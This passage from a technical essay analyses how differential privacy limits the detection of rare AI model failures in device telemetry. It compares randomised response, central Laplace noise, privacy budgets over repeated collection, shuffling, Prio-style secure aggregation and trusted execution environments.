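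The proofs above do not apply to Mangat's one-sided design, because it gives up part of the guarantee. The design divides the number of devices needed by e^ε/(e^ε − 1), which is 1.58 at ε = 1. This reduces the 83 billion devices to 52 billion, and the detection limit on 10 million devices from 9,100 to about 7,240. The factor is 2.5 at ε = 0.5 and 1.02 at ε = 4, so the reduction is smaller when there is less noise. The required number of devices still grows as 1/r².

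There remains the possibility that devices could do better by taking turns, with the collector adapting its question to each device in the light of earlier answers. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, rule out any escape by that route. Their bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much evidence an average observation gives for one hypothesis over another. Let M₁ and M₀ be the distributions of everything the collector receives from n devices if failures occur at rate r and if there are none. Then

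D(M₁‖M₀) + D(M₀‖M₁) ≤ 4 · (e^ε − 1)² · n · r²

The r² comes from the squared distance between the two distributions of true answers, which here differ only in that a share r of devices has "yes" instead of "no". The evidence from each report is therefore at most proportional to r², however the collector and the devices choose the messages.

The bound can be turned into a number of devices. An alarm with false-alarm probability α and detection probability β requires the left-hand side to be at least

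(β − α) · ln[β(1 − α) / (α(1 − β))]

because turning the messages into an alarm cannot create evidence that the messages lack. For an alarm at three standard deviations and a failure exactly at the threshold, α is 0.00135 and β is 0.5, which gives 3.29. At ε = 1 and a rate of 1 in 100,000, n must then be at least 2.8 billion. Equivalently, no local method on 10 million devices can achieve those error rates with fewer than about 1,700 failures. The example's 100 are out of reach even for a method nobody has invented yet.

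The figure of 83 billion for randomised response is about 30 times the bound of 2.8 billion. The gap is more likely due to a loose bound than to room for improvement, since Ghazi and colleagues show that nothing beats randomised response on a yes/no answer when each device answers independently of the others. Having devices answer in turn, so that later answers can depend on earlier ones, could conceivably help, but the inverse-square law would still apply.

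Duchi and colleagues also show why the law holds. Without privacy, a single true "yes" refutes the hypothesis of no failures, so the divergence is infinite. Their bound shows that the divergence is finite for any private report, so no single report is conclusive and the collector can only accumulate weak evidence from many. They say local privacy reduces the effective sample size from n to about ε²n when ε is small, and Kairouz and colleagues give the same rule for hypothesis tests. This rule could badly mislead someone planning to count failures. Extended to ε = 1, it would imply that privacy loses no information, whereas the example loses nearly all of it.

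For larger ε, *Frequency Estimation Under Multiparty Differential Privacy* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) proves that any local protocol for counting one-bit answers has error at least of order √n/e^(ε/2). The standard deviation of randomised response approaches √n/e^(ε/2) as ε grows. The proof treats every device's true answer as a fair coin toss, so it bears less directly on rare failures than the bound of Duchi and colleagues. Still, it suggests that halving the noise always requires raising ε by about 1.4.

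Knowing that most kinds of failure never happen doesn't remove the limit on detecting rare ones either. *Estimating Sparse Discrete Distributions Under Local Privacy and Communication Constraints* (Acharya, Kairouz and colleagues, 2020) shows that when only a few categories on a long list occur, knowing this greatly reduces the number of reports needed to cover the list, but the number still grows with the inverse square of the error allowed.

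### The smallest number of cases under central privacy

Central differential privacy avoids the noise from millions of devices, so it can reveal far rarer failures. It still has a limit, which follows from the definition of differential privacy alone.

Take a week in which k people had a failure, and let the system raise an alarm by any rule that is ε-differentially private. Now remove those k people from the data one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of an alarm by at most a factor of e^ε, so k removals change it by at most e^(kε). What is left is a slightly smaller fleet in which nothing went wrong, where any alarm is false. Therefore

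Pr[alarm with k failures] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[false alarm]

If the developer wants to detect the failure 90% of the time and accepts a false alarm in 0.1% of weeks, e^(kε) has to be at least 900, so k must be at least 6.8/ε. That is 7 cases at ε = 1 and 69 at ε = 0.1.

The Laplace mechanism comes close to this. To keep false alarms at 0.1%, the developer sets the threshold at ln(500)/ε, or 6.2 cases at ε = 1. For 90% detection, the true count must exceed the threshold by ln(5)/ε, for a total of 7.8/ε.

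| ε | Fewest cases the inequality allows | Cases the Laplace mechanism needs | Highest possible chance that one case raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 79 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 16 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 5.5% |

These formulas do not depend on the size of the fleet. Under central privacy, detection depends on the number of cases, whereas under local privacy it depends on the rate and becomes harder as the rate falls. At ε = 1, a trusted party that adds Laplace noise to the total can detect 8 failures among 10 million devices, while randomised response with the same ε and error rates needs about 13,300. Even at ε = 0.1, the alarm under central privacy would catch the example's 100 failures in 99 weeks out of 100, again assuming that the detectors made no mistakes.

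The last column of the table matters most for the worst failures. Suppose the assistant's advice kills one person. At ε = 1, that death can raise the chance of an alarm from 0.1% to at most 0.27%, because the noise hides whether any one person's record is in the data. This limit holds for any statistic the developer computes and any amount of computing power.

A developer can detect somewhat rarer failures by accepting more false alarms. If a false alarm is acceptable in one week out of twenty, the Laplace mechanism needs four cases at ε = 1 instead of eight, but a single case still sets off the alarm less than 14% of the time. Under the original error rates, a single case can be detected reliably only above ε = 6.8, where the guarantee allows a 900-fold change in the odds. The allowance δ does not remove this limit as long as it is far smaller than one divided by the number of devices. With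 δ at one in 100 million, it adds less than a thousandth of a percentage point to the chance of detecting seven cases at ε = 1.

The argument removes people, so k counts the people whose data the guarantee protects, and seven failures on one phone count as one case. A user who gets dangerous advice from the assistant every day for a week is therefore no easier to detect than a user who gets it once. If developers must learn of every such user, they need a channel outside the private count, and each user has to give up the protection that the count would have offered.

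### What local collection found in Chrome and Safari

RAPPOR was the first local system in wide use, and Google built it for a problem much like failure reporting. Malicious software was changing Chrome users' homepages and search engines without their consent, and Google wanted to know which websites were responsible. Because a person's homepage can reveal private information, Erlingsson and colleagues had each browser convert the homepage's address into a pattern of bits and randomise the bits before sending them. About 14 million people who had agreed to share usage statistics took part each day, with ε = 0.53 for a single report. To limit what a long series of reports could reveal, the browser stored one noisy version of its answer and reused it each time.

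Erlingsson and colleagues put the detection limit, "optimistically", at 0.1% of participants, or about 14,000 browsers with the same homepage. The threshold used here would be higher, about 20,800, for a plain yes/no question with the same ε and number of devices. They checked 8,616 candidate addresses and found enough statistical evidence of use for fewer than one in 200, but these accounted for roughly 85% of all homepages and included 31 unexpected domains. Those results were useful to a company looking for large-scale hijackers, but a hijacker with a few thousand victims would have gone undetected. A failure with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have affected 140 of the browsers, a hundredth of the 14,000 limit.

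They also tried RAPPOR on a smaller group of 10,133 Windows computers to estimate how common a particular malicious program was. The computers sent 186,792 reports with the names of running programs, at ε = 1.07 per report. RAPPOR detected the program, with an estimated share of 2.6% of reports, four standard deviations above zero. It identified only nine other programs, all ordinary parts of Windows, although each machine had contributed about 18 names on average. All ten had shares of at least 2.5%, whereas the researchers had hoped to find anything above 1.5%. The total privacy loss was also greater than the quoted ε suggests, because that figure covers one report and most machines sent many.

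In a simulation with a million reports and known true answers, RAPPOR recovered the strings that more than about 1% of users had. Two of the 47 strings it returned were not in the data, even though Erlingsson and colleagues had applied a strict correction for testing many candidates. Without such a correction, a threshold of three standard deviations would produce about a dozen false discoveries by chance among Chrome's 8,616 candidates.

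Google has since retired RAPPOR. Apple began its own local collection in 2017, partly to learn which websites use unusually large amounts of energy or crash in its Safari browser. Reports of these websites are closer to failure reports than reports of homepages are. They also suit the method better than reports of dangerous medical advice do, because a badly written page drains the battery of nearly everyone who opens it. If the site is popular, the same domain turns up on a great many devices.

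## How repeated collection uses up the privacy budget

The detection limits above are for a single report from each device. A developer who wants to notice a faulty update within days has to ask again every week, and the noise that makes one answer ambiguous averages out over many answers. Suppose the assistant gives one user dangerous advice every week for a year, and her device sends each weekly report at ε = 1. Her device sends about 38 "yes" answers in 52 weeks, while a device without failures sends about 14. Chance rarely shifts either number by as much as ten, so a collector who keeps the reports can tell the two devices apart almost perfectly.

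*On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015) states the two basic rules of composition, the way privacy losses combine. If two procedures with losses ε₁ and ε₂ both use a person's data, the loss from publishing both results is ε₁ + ε₂. If they use data from separate groups of people, the loss is only the larger of the two. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) states that T reports from a device, each with loss ε, can be up to e^(Tε) times as likely under one history of the device's data as under another. For 52 weekly reports at ε = 1, that limit is a 23-digit number, so the guarantee offers no meaningful protection over the year.

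Privacy losses also add up across kinds of failure. A device that reports separately on twenty kinds every week sends 1,040 reports a year. If those reports split a total privacy budget of ε = 1 equally, a failure has to affect 9.9 million of the 10 million devices in one week to reach the alarm threshold.

Joseph, Ullman and colleagues (2018) argued in *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* that Google, Apple and Microsoft were collecting data repeatedly with algorithms designed for a single use, and that their systems gave no meaningful privacy guarantee over long periods.

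### One event, one week or one person

The budget a developer needs depends on the privacy unit. The narrowest unit is one event, here one conversation. Suppose each user has 50 conversations a week and the device reports on every one at ε = 1. The guarantee for the whole week is then only ε = 50. Detection is also worse unless the assistant fails several times on each affected device. With one report per device per week, the alarm threshold is 9,100 devices. Reporting every conversation increases the number of noisy reports from 10 million to 500 million, which raises the threshold to 64,000 failed conversations.

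Research on continuous monitoring nevertheless often protects single events. In the streaming method of Huang and colleagues, for example, one ε covers all messages over the whole period, but only for histories that differ in a single item. A patient who gets bad advice in 52 different weeks has 52 items to protect, and that ε does not cover them all together.

For a failure that happens once, a weekly unit gives more protection than the yearly sum suggests. A year with one failure differs from a year with none in only one week, so weekly reports at ε = 1 can shift the odds between the two by at most a factor of 2.7. People who experience repeated failures get much less protection.

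The widest unit is all of a person's reports, so one budget must last as long as the person uses the device. One compromise is a guarantee that covers any period of a few consecutive weeks, which Ding and colleagues mention as a weaker alternative. The table shows the effect of each choice if every device sends a yes/no report every week and ε = 1 covers the whole unit.

| Privacy unit | ε for each weekly report | Smallest count that reaches the alarm threshold in one week |
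|---|---|---|
| One person for a week | 1 | 9,100 |
| One person for any four consecutive weeks | 0.25 | 37,800 |
| One person for a year | 0.019 | 493,000 |
| One person for ten years | 0.0019 | 4.9 million |

The table has no row for indefinite collection because an equal weekly share of a fixed budget shrinks to zero when collection has no end date.

### Spending ε = 1 over a year

With the budget split over 52 weeks, a device sends the true answer 50.5% of the time and the false one 49.5%. The weekly estimate has a standard deviation of about 164,000 devices, so the threshold is 493,000 devices, or one in twenty.

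The developer can cut the threshold to about 66,000 devices by asking each device only once a year. At the start of the year, each device picks one of the 52 weeks at random. It answers in that week at the full ε = 1 and sends nothing in the others. About 192,000 devices answer each week, and the developer multiplies the count estimated from their answers by 52.

Both plans use the same privacy budget, but reducing the number of respondents adds less noise than reducing ε by the same factor. When ε is small, dividing it by 52 multiplies the noise by 52, while dividing the number of respondents by 52 multiplies the noise in the scaled-up estimate by only √52, or about 7.2. One answer at ε = 1 carries as much information as about 2,900 answers at ε = 1/52, so the developer gets a much more accurate estimate by collecting fewer, less noisy answers.

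If a failure continues at the same level all year, the developer can average the 52 estimates from the random-week plan, which brings the threshold back to 9,100, the same as if all devices had answered in one week. If a failure lasts only one week, the developer can use only that week's estimate. About two of the example's 100 affected devices would be due to answer that week, and in one case out of seven, none would be.

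A finer accounting of the total loss can stretch the budget, though not by much here. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that k repetitions weaken privacy by a factor of roughly √k rather than k. The precise version, known as advanced composition, requires a small allowance δ and gives a total of

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in 100 million, this bound is smaller than the plain sum kε only after about 40 reports. For 52 reports, it allows ε = 0.022 each instead of 0.019, which lowers the threshold from 493,000 to 426,000. The advantage grows over many years, but the random-week plan is still better and needs no δ.

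### Stored answers

Averaging works only if the device draws new noise each time. With memoisation, which RAPPOR used in Chrome, the device draws a noisy answer once for each possible true value, stores it, and sends the stored answer whenever that value comes up. If a person's homepage never changes, a hundred reports then reveal no more than one.

Microsoft wanted to collect a less stable value, the number of seconds people spend in an application. Small daily changes in this number would keep triggering different stored answers, so Ding and colleagues had each device first round the number to one of a few levels. Each device chose its own random offset for the rounding, so the rounding errors cancel across the population. Microsoft deployed the system on millions of Windows 10 devices, starting with volunteers in its testing programme, and collected data every six hours at ε = 1.

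Stored answers give little protection for a failure that happens once. The device sends its stored answer for "no" for 51 weeks and its stored answer for "yes" in the week of the failure. At ε = 1 the two stored answers differ on 61% of devices, and on those devices the report changes for exactly one week. A device without failures never changes its report. In the example, a collector who can link each device's reports would therefore see about 61 devices change and know at once, and for certain, that those devices had failed.

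Ding and colleagues acknowledge that memoisation violates differential privacy. They consider the leak limited because a change in the answer shows only that the value changed, not what it was before or after. That is reasonable for data such as time spent in an application, but when almost every true answer is "no", the fact that the value changed is the information that needs protecting.

Their formal guarantee is that a user blends in with others whose behaviour changes on the same days. In data on 3 million users over 31 days, more than 2 million had one constant pattern, but between 1% and 5% shared their pattern with at most one other person. Joseph and colleagues object that such a guarantee may not protect people who use their devices in unusual ways. People with rare failures are unusual in this sense.

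Both companies added a second layer of noise. RAPPOR randomises the stored answer again before each report, partly because a fixed pattern of bits would serve as an identifier. In Microsoft's system, the device flips its stored bit with 20% probability each time it reports. Ding and colleagues report that a single round then has ε = 0.686, although their formula gives 0.57 for these settings. For a one-week failure, even a collector who has worked out both stored answers could shift the odds that the device had failed by a factor of at most four. But the fresh noise hides the failures from the developer too. The flips give the weekly total a standard deviation of about 1,260 devices, while 100 failures change it by 28.

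### Paying for changes instead of weeks

A device that fails at most once a year does not need a separate privacy budget for each of its 52 weekly reports. Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018) use this observation in *Amplification by Shuffling* to build a local method, which assumes that each device's yes/no value changes at most k times. The device enforces this limit by ignoring any further changes. The total privacy loss stays at ε however many weeks the collection lasts.

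The method estimates running totals, such as how many devices have had a failure so far. It arranges the weeks in a binary tree, with single weeks at the bottom, pairs of weeks above them, then blocks of four, and so on. Each device picks one level at random. At the end of each block on that level, it reports, with noise, whether its value changed during the block. If nothing changed, it sends the result of a fair coin toss. The server can assemble any running total from a few blocks, so the error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weeks.

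With constants included, the error bound in the proof is about 530,000 devices at 95% confidence for 10 million devices, 64 weeks, one change and ε = 1, which is no better than splitting the budget. The bound is cautious, since three standard deviations of the running total are between 100,000 and 250,000 devices, depending on the week. Even with this smaller error, the random-week plan has a lower threshold.

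Most of that noise comes from keeping running totals, which the developer does not need in order to notice new failures. *Randomize the Future* (Ohrimenko, Wirth and Wu, 2021) describes a simple component that suits weekly failure flags better. In a week without a failure, the device tosses a fair coin and sends the result. In its one week with a failure, it sends "yes" with the usual probability for ε = 1, which is 73.1%. The probability of any given series of reports then differs by at most a factor of e between any two permitted histories. The threshold is about 20,500 devices in any week.

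Ordinary randomised response does slightly better under the same limit. A failure in March and a failure in October produce histories that differ in two weeks, so weekly reports at ε = 0.5 add up to a total ε of at most 1. The one-off table gives 18,800 for that setting. This total does not depend on the number of weeks, so the guarantee covers the person indefinitely, provided the device never reports a second failure.

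The same reasoning eliminates most of the privacy loss that extra categories would otherwise add. Microsoft uses a version of it, since nobody can spend more than six hours across all applications in a six-hour period. According to Ding and colleagues' figures, collecting from any number of applications raises the loss per round from 0.686 to only 1.672. If a device may only ever report one failure of one kind, two histories still differ in at most two of its answers, so with twenty kinds of failure the threshold for each stays at 18,800.

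False flags can also use up a device's limit. If a detector has a specificity of 99.9% per week, about 5% of devices would spend their only report on a false flag within a year, and later failures on those devices would not be counted. Raising the limit to k = 4 adds noise, which increases the simple component's threshold to about 76,000. Ohrimenko and colleagues reduce this growth from k to √k by coordinating the noise across a device's changes, and they cite a lower bound showing that further improvements can only be logarithmic. That bound still contains √n, so none of these methods can detect 100 failures among 10 million devices.

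### Letting the devices vote

Joseph and colleagues save privacy budget by measuring a rate again only when it seems to have changed. In each period, every device compares its recent data with its data from the last update and sends a noisy vote on whether to replace the collector's public estimate. Devices vote for replacement more often when they see a larger change. If enough do, all devices take part in a new measurement by randomised response. Once a device reaches its cap on truthful votes and measurements, it sends only noise, so the privacy guarantee holds even if the assumptions about the data are wrong.

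The accuracy depends on the devices falling into groups whose members share the same underlying rate, and on the smallest group being large enough for its votes to stand out from the noise. For 10 million devices in a single group, 52 weekly periods, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, the paper's condition requires more than about 75,000 devices that change together.

A rare failure also changes a device's failure rate too little for the device to vote. Under the paper's rule for these settings, a device votes for an update only if its own failure rate has changed by more than about 7/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of observations in a period. With 50 conversations a week, this threshold is above 1, so a device would not vote even if every answer on it was dangerous. The method suits frequent behaviour that shifts across whole populations, such as which websites people visit.

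### Paying only for alarms

Central differential privacy allows a form of monitoring that uses much less of the privacy budget. If a trusted party splits ε = 1 over 52 weekly counts and adds Laplace noise to each, keeping the same weekly false-alarm rate of 0.135% requires an alarm threshold of about 307 cases. The example's 100 failures would set off this alarm less than 1% of the time. But in most weeks the developer only needs to know that the count is below the threshold.

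The sparse vector technique uses this. The trusted party first adds noise to the threshold and keeps the result secret. Each week it adds fresh noise to the count, compares the noisy count with the noisy threshold, and announces only "below" or "above". It stops after a set number of "above" answers. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) points out that once noise has been added to the threshold, a "below" answer uses up no more of the privacy budget.

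The noise on the secret threshold protects a person in every quiet week at once. Adding someone raises each weekly count by at most 1, so if the threshold were also 1 higher, every "below" would still be "below". The noise makes those two threshold values almost equally likely, so a long run of quiet weeks reveals no more than a short one. Only an "above" needs additional protection, which comes from the noise on that week's count.

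For k checks and one alarm, the standard error bound is

8 · (ln k + ln(2/β)) / ε

where β is the probability that any of the checks breaks the bound. With 52 checks, ε = 1 and β = 5%, it comes to about 61 cases. If the developer sets the threshold at 61, there is a 95% chance that a year without failures passes without a false alarm and that any week with more than 122 cases sets one off. The bound is conservative. With that threshold, 100 failures in a week would escape detection only about once in 26,000 times.

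Each further alarm uses as much of the privacy budget as the first. A developer who wants to raise up to four alarms in a year has to divide ε among them, which raises the bound to about 245 cases. An alarm doesn't include a count, so finding out how many people are affected uses more of the budget. If the failure continues, it will set off the next alarm a week later, and the budget may run out before engineers have fixed the first fault.

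The method is easy to get wrong. Lyu, Su and Li (2016) found in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* that most of its published variants were not private. Researchers have since used software to check the proofs, and *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) includes a machine-checked proof for one version. Joseph and colleagues note that the method provably has no local counterpart, so a developer who wants these savings has to trust somebody with the true counts.

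If a failure happens to each person only once, the collection can use even less of the privacy budget by having the trusted party remember whom it has already counted and never count the same person twice. Removing a person then changes only one weekly count, by 1, so every week can use the full ε = 1. The threshold of about 6 cases from the one-off calculation then applies every week, for as long as the collection lasts. The sparse vector technique is more useful when the same people have repeated failures and the developer wants each week's count to include them.

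Detector errors shrink the differences between these methods. With the detector described earlier, false flags vary so much from week to week that the alarm threshold has to be at least 300 above the usual level, even without any privacy noise. Splitting the budget would raise that minimum to roughly 370. Until detectors become much more precise, improving the detector will help the developer more than improving how the privacy budget is allocated.

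### Apple's budgets

Users can have trouble finding out how a company uses its privacy budget. Apple announced local differential privacy in 2016 without publishing its settings. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out by decompiling the code, tracing it as it ran, and changing the configuration files to see what happened.

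The privacy loss for each item was 1 or 2, in line with academic practice, but the system allowed several items a day. The total permitted loss was 16 a day across new words, emoji, links into apps and search hints. The links did not seem to work on the Mac yet, so the actual maximum there was 6 a day. On iPhones with iOS 10.1.1, it was 14 a day.

The software topped up the budget every day and carried over whatever a user had left unused. It permitted a total privacy loss of 16 a day, or 5,840 over a year. The carry-over would be a particular problem for failure reports, because a device that had sent no reports for months would have a large balance and could use it just when its owner had something to hide. Tang and colleagues give the example of a user who types no emoji for 20 days, then two in each of ten languages on one day. The device sends ten of them in that day's report, for a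 loss of 10.

Apple took other precautions. The reports carried no user or device identifiers, and the code blocked items with an ε above 2. Joseph and colleagues concede that such steps make it hard to combine a person's reports, and that the real protection may be strong even though the formal guarantee is not. But Apple could change the settings without telling anyone. In a test version of iOS 11, Tang and colleagues saw the permitted daily privacy loss rise by at least 29. Part of the increase came from reports of websites that drain the battery in Safari, with up to ten items per report at ε = 1 each.

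Tang and colleagues called on Apple to publish its code and its rate of privacy loss, and to let users adjust that rate. According to Apple's page *Apple Intelligence & Privacy*, dated 12 December 2025, Apple may use "privacy-preserving techniques" to learn about aggregate trends, including in the content that its AI features process, if users have opted in to sharing device analytics. The page gives no ε, no limit on the number of reports and no period over which a limit would apply. Apple's technical documents may be more specific, but users can't work out their total privacy loss from that page when deciding whether to opt in. Even a published budget protects users only if the software keeps to it, and outsiders can check that more easily if protected hardware enforces the limit.

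## Adding noise to the total, and who must then be trusted

At ε = 1, a trusted party that adds noise once to the total can detect 8 failures among 10 million devices, while randomised response needs thousands of failures. But if the developer is the trusted party, it receives every true answer. Three arrangements come close to the same accuracy without giving the developer every true answer. Shuffling breaks the link between an answer and its sender. Secure aggregation lets servers compute a sum without seeing the individual values. A trusted execution environment counts the answers in a part of a processor that its operator cannot read. Users still have to trust someone in each arrangement, but who they trust and what leaks if that trust is misplaced differ.

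### Shuffling

A shuffler is a server between the devices and the developer, preferably run by another organisation. The weekly collection then works as follows.

1. Each device randomises its answer as before and encrypts it so that only the developer can read it.
2. The device sends the encrypted answer to the shuffler, which knows the sender but cannot read the answer.
3. The shuffler waits for a full batch, deletes network addresses and arrival times, and forwards the answers in random order.
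4. The developer decrypts the answers and counts how many are "yes".

The message must contain only the answer, since a device model and a language setting could re-identify the sender. All "yes" messages then look the same, so the developer learns only how many there are.

Randomised response at ε = 9.1 can barely detect the example's 100 failures, and a device's "yes" then multiplies the odds that it had a failure by about 9,000. Shuffling hides that "yes" among about 1,117 false ones (standard deviation 33). Someone trying to learn about one device sees only a total of about 1,217, which that device can change by at most one.

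Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, prove a general bound based on this idea. Every other device has some probability of sending a message that could equally have come from the person in question, and the authors call such messages clones. If n devices each randomise with a local privacy loss of ε₀, the shuffled answers are (ε, δ)-differentially private with

ε ≤ ln[1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8 · √(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8 · e^ε₀/n)]

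provided that ε₀ is no larger than ln[n/(16 · ln(2/δ))]. For 10 million devices and δ = 10⁻⁸, that limit is 10.4, so ε₀ = 9.1 is allowed. The term added to 1 comes to 1.07, which gives ε = ln 2.07, or about 0.73. Apart from the allowance δ, the week's result can therefore multiply the odds by at most 2.1 instead of 9,000.

An earlier bound by Erlingsson and colleagues grew with e^(3ε₀), which made it useless at this setting. *Stronger Privacy Amplification by Shuffling for Rényi and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2022) gives a tighter formula, which yields an ε of 0.56. Feldman and colleagues later found an error in the proof of their general theorem, but the corrected version still covers randomised response. Both formulas give loose upper bounds because they apply to many methods. Calculating the distribution of the total directly, for yes/no answers only,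 gives an ε of about 0.15.

With shuffling, the noise needed for a given ε hardly depends on the size of the fleet. Shvets (2026), in *Minimax Binary Counting under Shuffle Privacy*, cites an error of order √(ln(1/δ))/ε for shuffled randomised response. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the whole fleet has to produce only about 50 false "yes" answers a week, so the count has a standard deviation of about 7 devices, compared with 1.4 for Laplace noise on the total. Shvets's results imply that no other method in which every device sends one message by the same random procedure can do much better in a large fleet.

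The number of false answers cannot fall much further. If a fleet without failures produces λ false "yes" answers on average, the chance that it produces none is e^(−λ). In a week with no false "yes" answers, a single true "yes" would be the only one in the total. The chance of such a week has to be below δ, so λ must be at least 18 here.

If the shuffler colludes with the developer, only the local guarantee remains. At ε₀ = 9.1, the two would have the same list as a thief who stole unshuffled reports, with one name in twelve correct. At the more accurate setting, with 50 false answers, ε₀ is 12.2 and two names in three would be correct. Feldman and colleagues describe the local guarantee as an extra layer of protection that the central form lacks, but at these values it protects very little. A developer who takes collusion seriously could choose ε₀ = 4. A dishonest shuffler could then raise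 the odds at most 55-fold, and with an honest one ε would be below 0.08, but the detection limit would be 1,310 devices, the same as without shuffling.

The developer could also weaken the protection by adding fake devices. It would know their answers and could subtract them, so they wouldn't help hide the real devices' answers. If 9 million of the 10 million senders were fake, the real ones would produce only about 112 false "yes" answers, and the directly calculated ε would rise from 0.15 to about 0.57.

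### Secure aggregation

A developer who wants only a total doesn't need to see individual messages, even anonymous ones. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to give a server only the sum of the messages. The sum reveals no more than the shuffled values do, so the bounds for shuffling also apply to it. According to Feldman and colleagues, Apple and Google used such a bound in the analytics for Exposure Notification, their system for warning phone users about contact with people who had Covid-19.

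Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, splits each answer between two or more servers run by separate organisations. With two servers, both use the same prime number p, which is larger than the number of devices. A device represents its answer x as 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no" and picks a random number r below p. It sends r to one server and x − r to the other, calculating modulo p (keeping only the remainder after division by p). If p is 97, a "yes" might become 35 and 63, which add up to 98 and leave a remainder of 1. Either share alone is just a random number. Each server adds up its shares, and they combine only their sums, modulo p, to get the number of "yes" answers.

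Because the servers cannot see the answers, they also cannot see whether an answer makes sense. A dishonest device could split the number 5,000 and create a false alarm, or split −100 and cancel every failure in the example. Prio therefore requires each device to attach a validity proof. For a yes/no question, the device has to prove that

x · (x − 1) = 0

which holds modulo a prime only if x is 0 or 1. The device does the multiplication itself and splits the intermediate results between the servers too. The servers then run a random check on their shares and exchange a few numbers, which show whether the equation holds but reveal nothing else about x. They discard any report that fails.

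The answers stay secret if at least one server is honest. The total is correct only if all of them are honest, because any server can change its own sum. The developer can run one of the servers, but it must not control them all.

The exact sum still needs noise. Two servers can each add full Laplace noise, so that the noise from one honest server is enough. At ε = 1, the noise in the total then has a standard deviation of 2.0. Alternatively, each device can add a small share of the noise. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that this is partly a response to Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many devices. An operator who fills a batch with fake devices, leaving only one real device, can subtract the fake devices' known answers from an exact sum to find the real answer.

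Each device's share of the noise can be very small. For example, each device could draw a random whole number from a distribution chosen so that 10 million draws add up to a whole-number version of Laplace noise. At ε = 1, almost every device draws zero, and on average fewer than one device in the fleet adds any noise. The total is as accurate as if a trusted party had added the noise. However, anyone who decrypted a single report would almost certainly see the device's true answer, so the protection depends entirely on the aggregation. The developer should also allow for devices that drop out or refuse to add noise. If only half of them can be relied on, doubling the variance of each share raises the standard deviation of the total noise from about 1.4 to 1.9.

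Adding noise on devices complicates the validity proof. A noisy report may be 3 or −2, so the servers must accept a wider range of values, and a dishonest device can choose the most extreme value in that range. Randomised response at a high ε₀ avoids this because every report remains 0 or 1. It raises the standard deviation from 1.4 to about 7, which seems a small drawback given how simple the check becomes.

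### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment can calculate the true total and add Laplace noise once, as a trusted party would, and outsiders can check which code it runs. The developer can also use it for more complicated analyses than a sum. Google has built its recent analytics on this method. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in the Android keyboard Gboard, and Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues describe the general system. A device's report passes through this system as follows.

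1. The device obtains an encryption key from a key management service, which itself runs in a trusted execution environment. The processor signs a statement of which software the service is running, a process called attestation, and the device checks the statement.
2. The device encrypts its report and attaches an access policy. The policy names the exact programs that may process the report, their values of ε and δ, and how many results may include it.
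3. Ordinary servers store the encrypted report and pass it along, but cannot read it.
4. A processing program in another trusted execution environment asks for the decryption key. The key service releases it only if the program matches the policy.
5. The program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the data, adds noise and releases the result.

Before uploading, the device also checks that the key service's software and the access policy appear in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. This stops Google from showing one policy to researchers and another to a particular user. The relevant source code is public, so anyone can compile it and check that it produces the programs in the log. Google could still publish a policy with a large ε, but outsiders could see it, whereas Tang and colleagues had to decompile Apple's software to learn the ε it used.

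The key service also keeps a record of the privacy budget. Without this record, an operator could run the same analysis on the same reports many times and average out the noise. A program must update the record before its result can leave the protected environment. The service keeps the record in the same protected memory as the decryption keys, so restarting the service to erase the record would destroy the keys too.

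However, in the system that Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues describe, the privacy unit is one upload, so the budget covers only a single report. A device that sends a failure report every week gets a separate ε for each one, and the losses add up over the year as before. Cheu and colleagues plan to support other privacy units. In a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon reports a guarantee of ε = 1 per user for one use of the system in Google's Recorder app.

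The Gboard deployment shows how much the method can improve accuracy. Gboard needs to learn new words that many people type without learning private ones. The previous system used local noise with ε = 10 per device per day, took weeks, and often found nothing in languages with few users. The new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Its ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week, compared with up to 70 per week under the old system.

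These two numbers rest on different assumptions. The old guarantee was weak, but it held even if Google looked at every report. The new one holds only if the processor's contents stay secret. If that protection fails, an attacker could read the uploaded words without any added noise.

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues state that the system does not yet protect against leaks through side channels, which are clues that an operator can observe from outside, such as the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs and the pattern of memory accesses. If every device sends a failure report of the same length on the same schedule, the operator cannot use length or timing to tell a "yes" from a "no". Memory accesses are harder to disguise, because they depend on how the program handles each report. Tandon's slides list confidentiality among the properties of these processors but add the footnote "With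 known attacks on current hardware". The design also assumes that the chip maker does not collude with the company running the analysis.

Fake devices do less harm here than with shuffling. The key service does not keep them out, but the program adds the full amount of noise no matter how many reports are fake, so a real person's privacy guarantee stays the same.

### A one-message protocol and Android's safety classifiers

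An attacker would have to defeat both protected hardware and secure aggregation if a system combined them. Until recently, this was difficult because phones go offline. In the usual design with one server, each device adds random masks to its value, and the masks cancel out in the sum. If a phone disappears partway through, its masks no longer cancel and other phones have to help remove them, which takes several rounds of messages.

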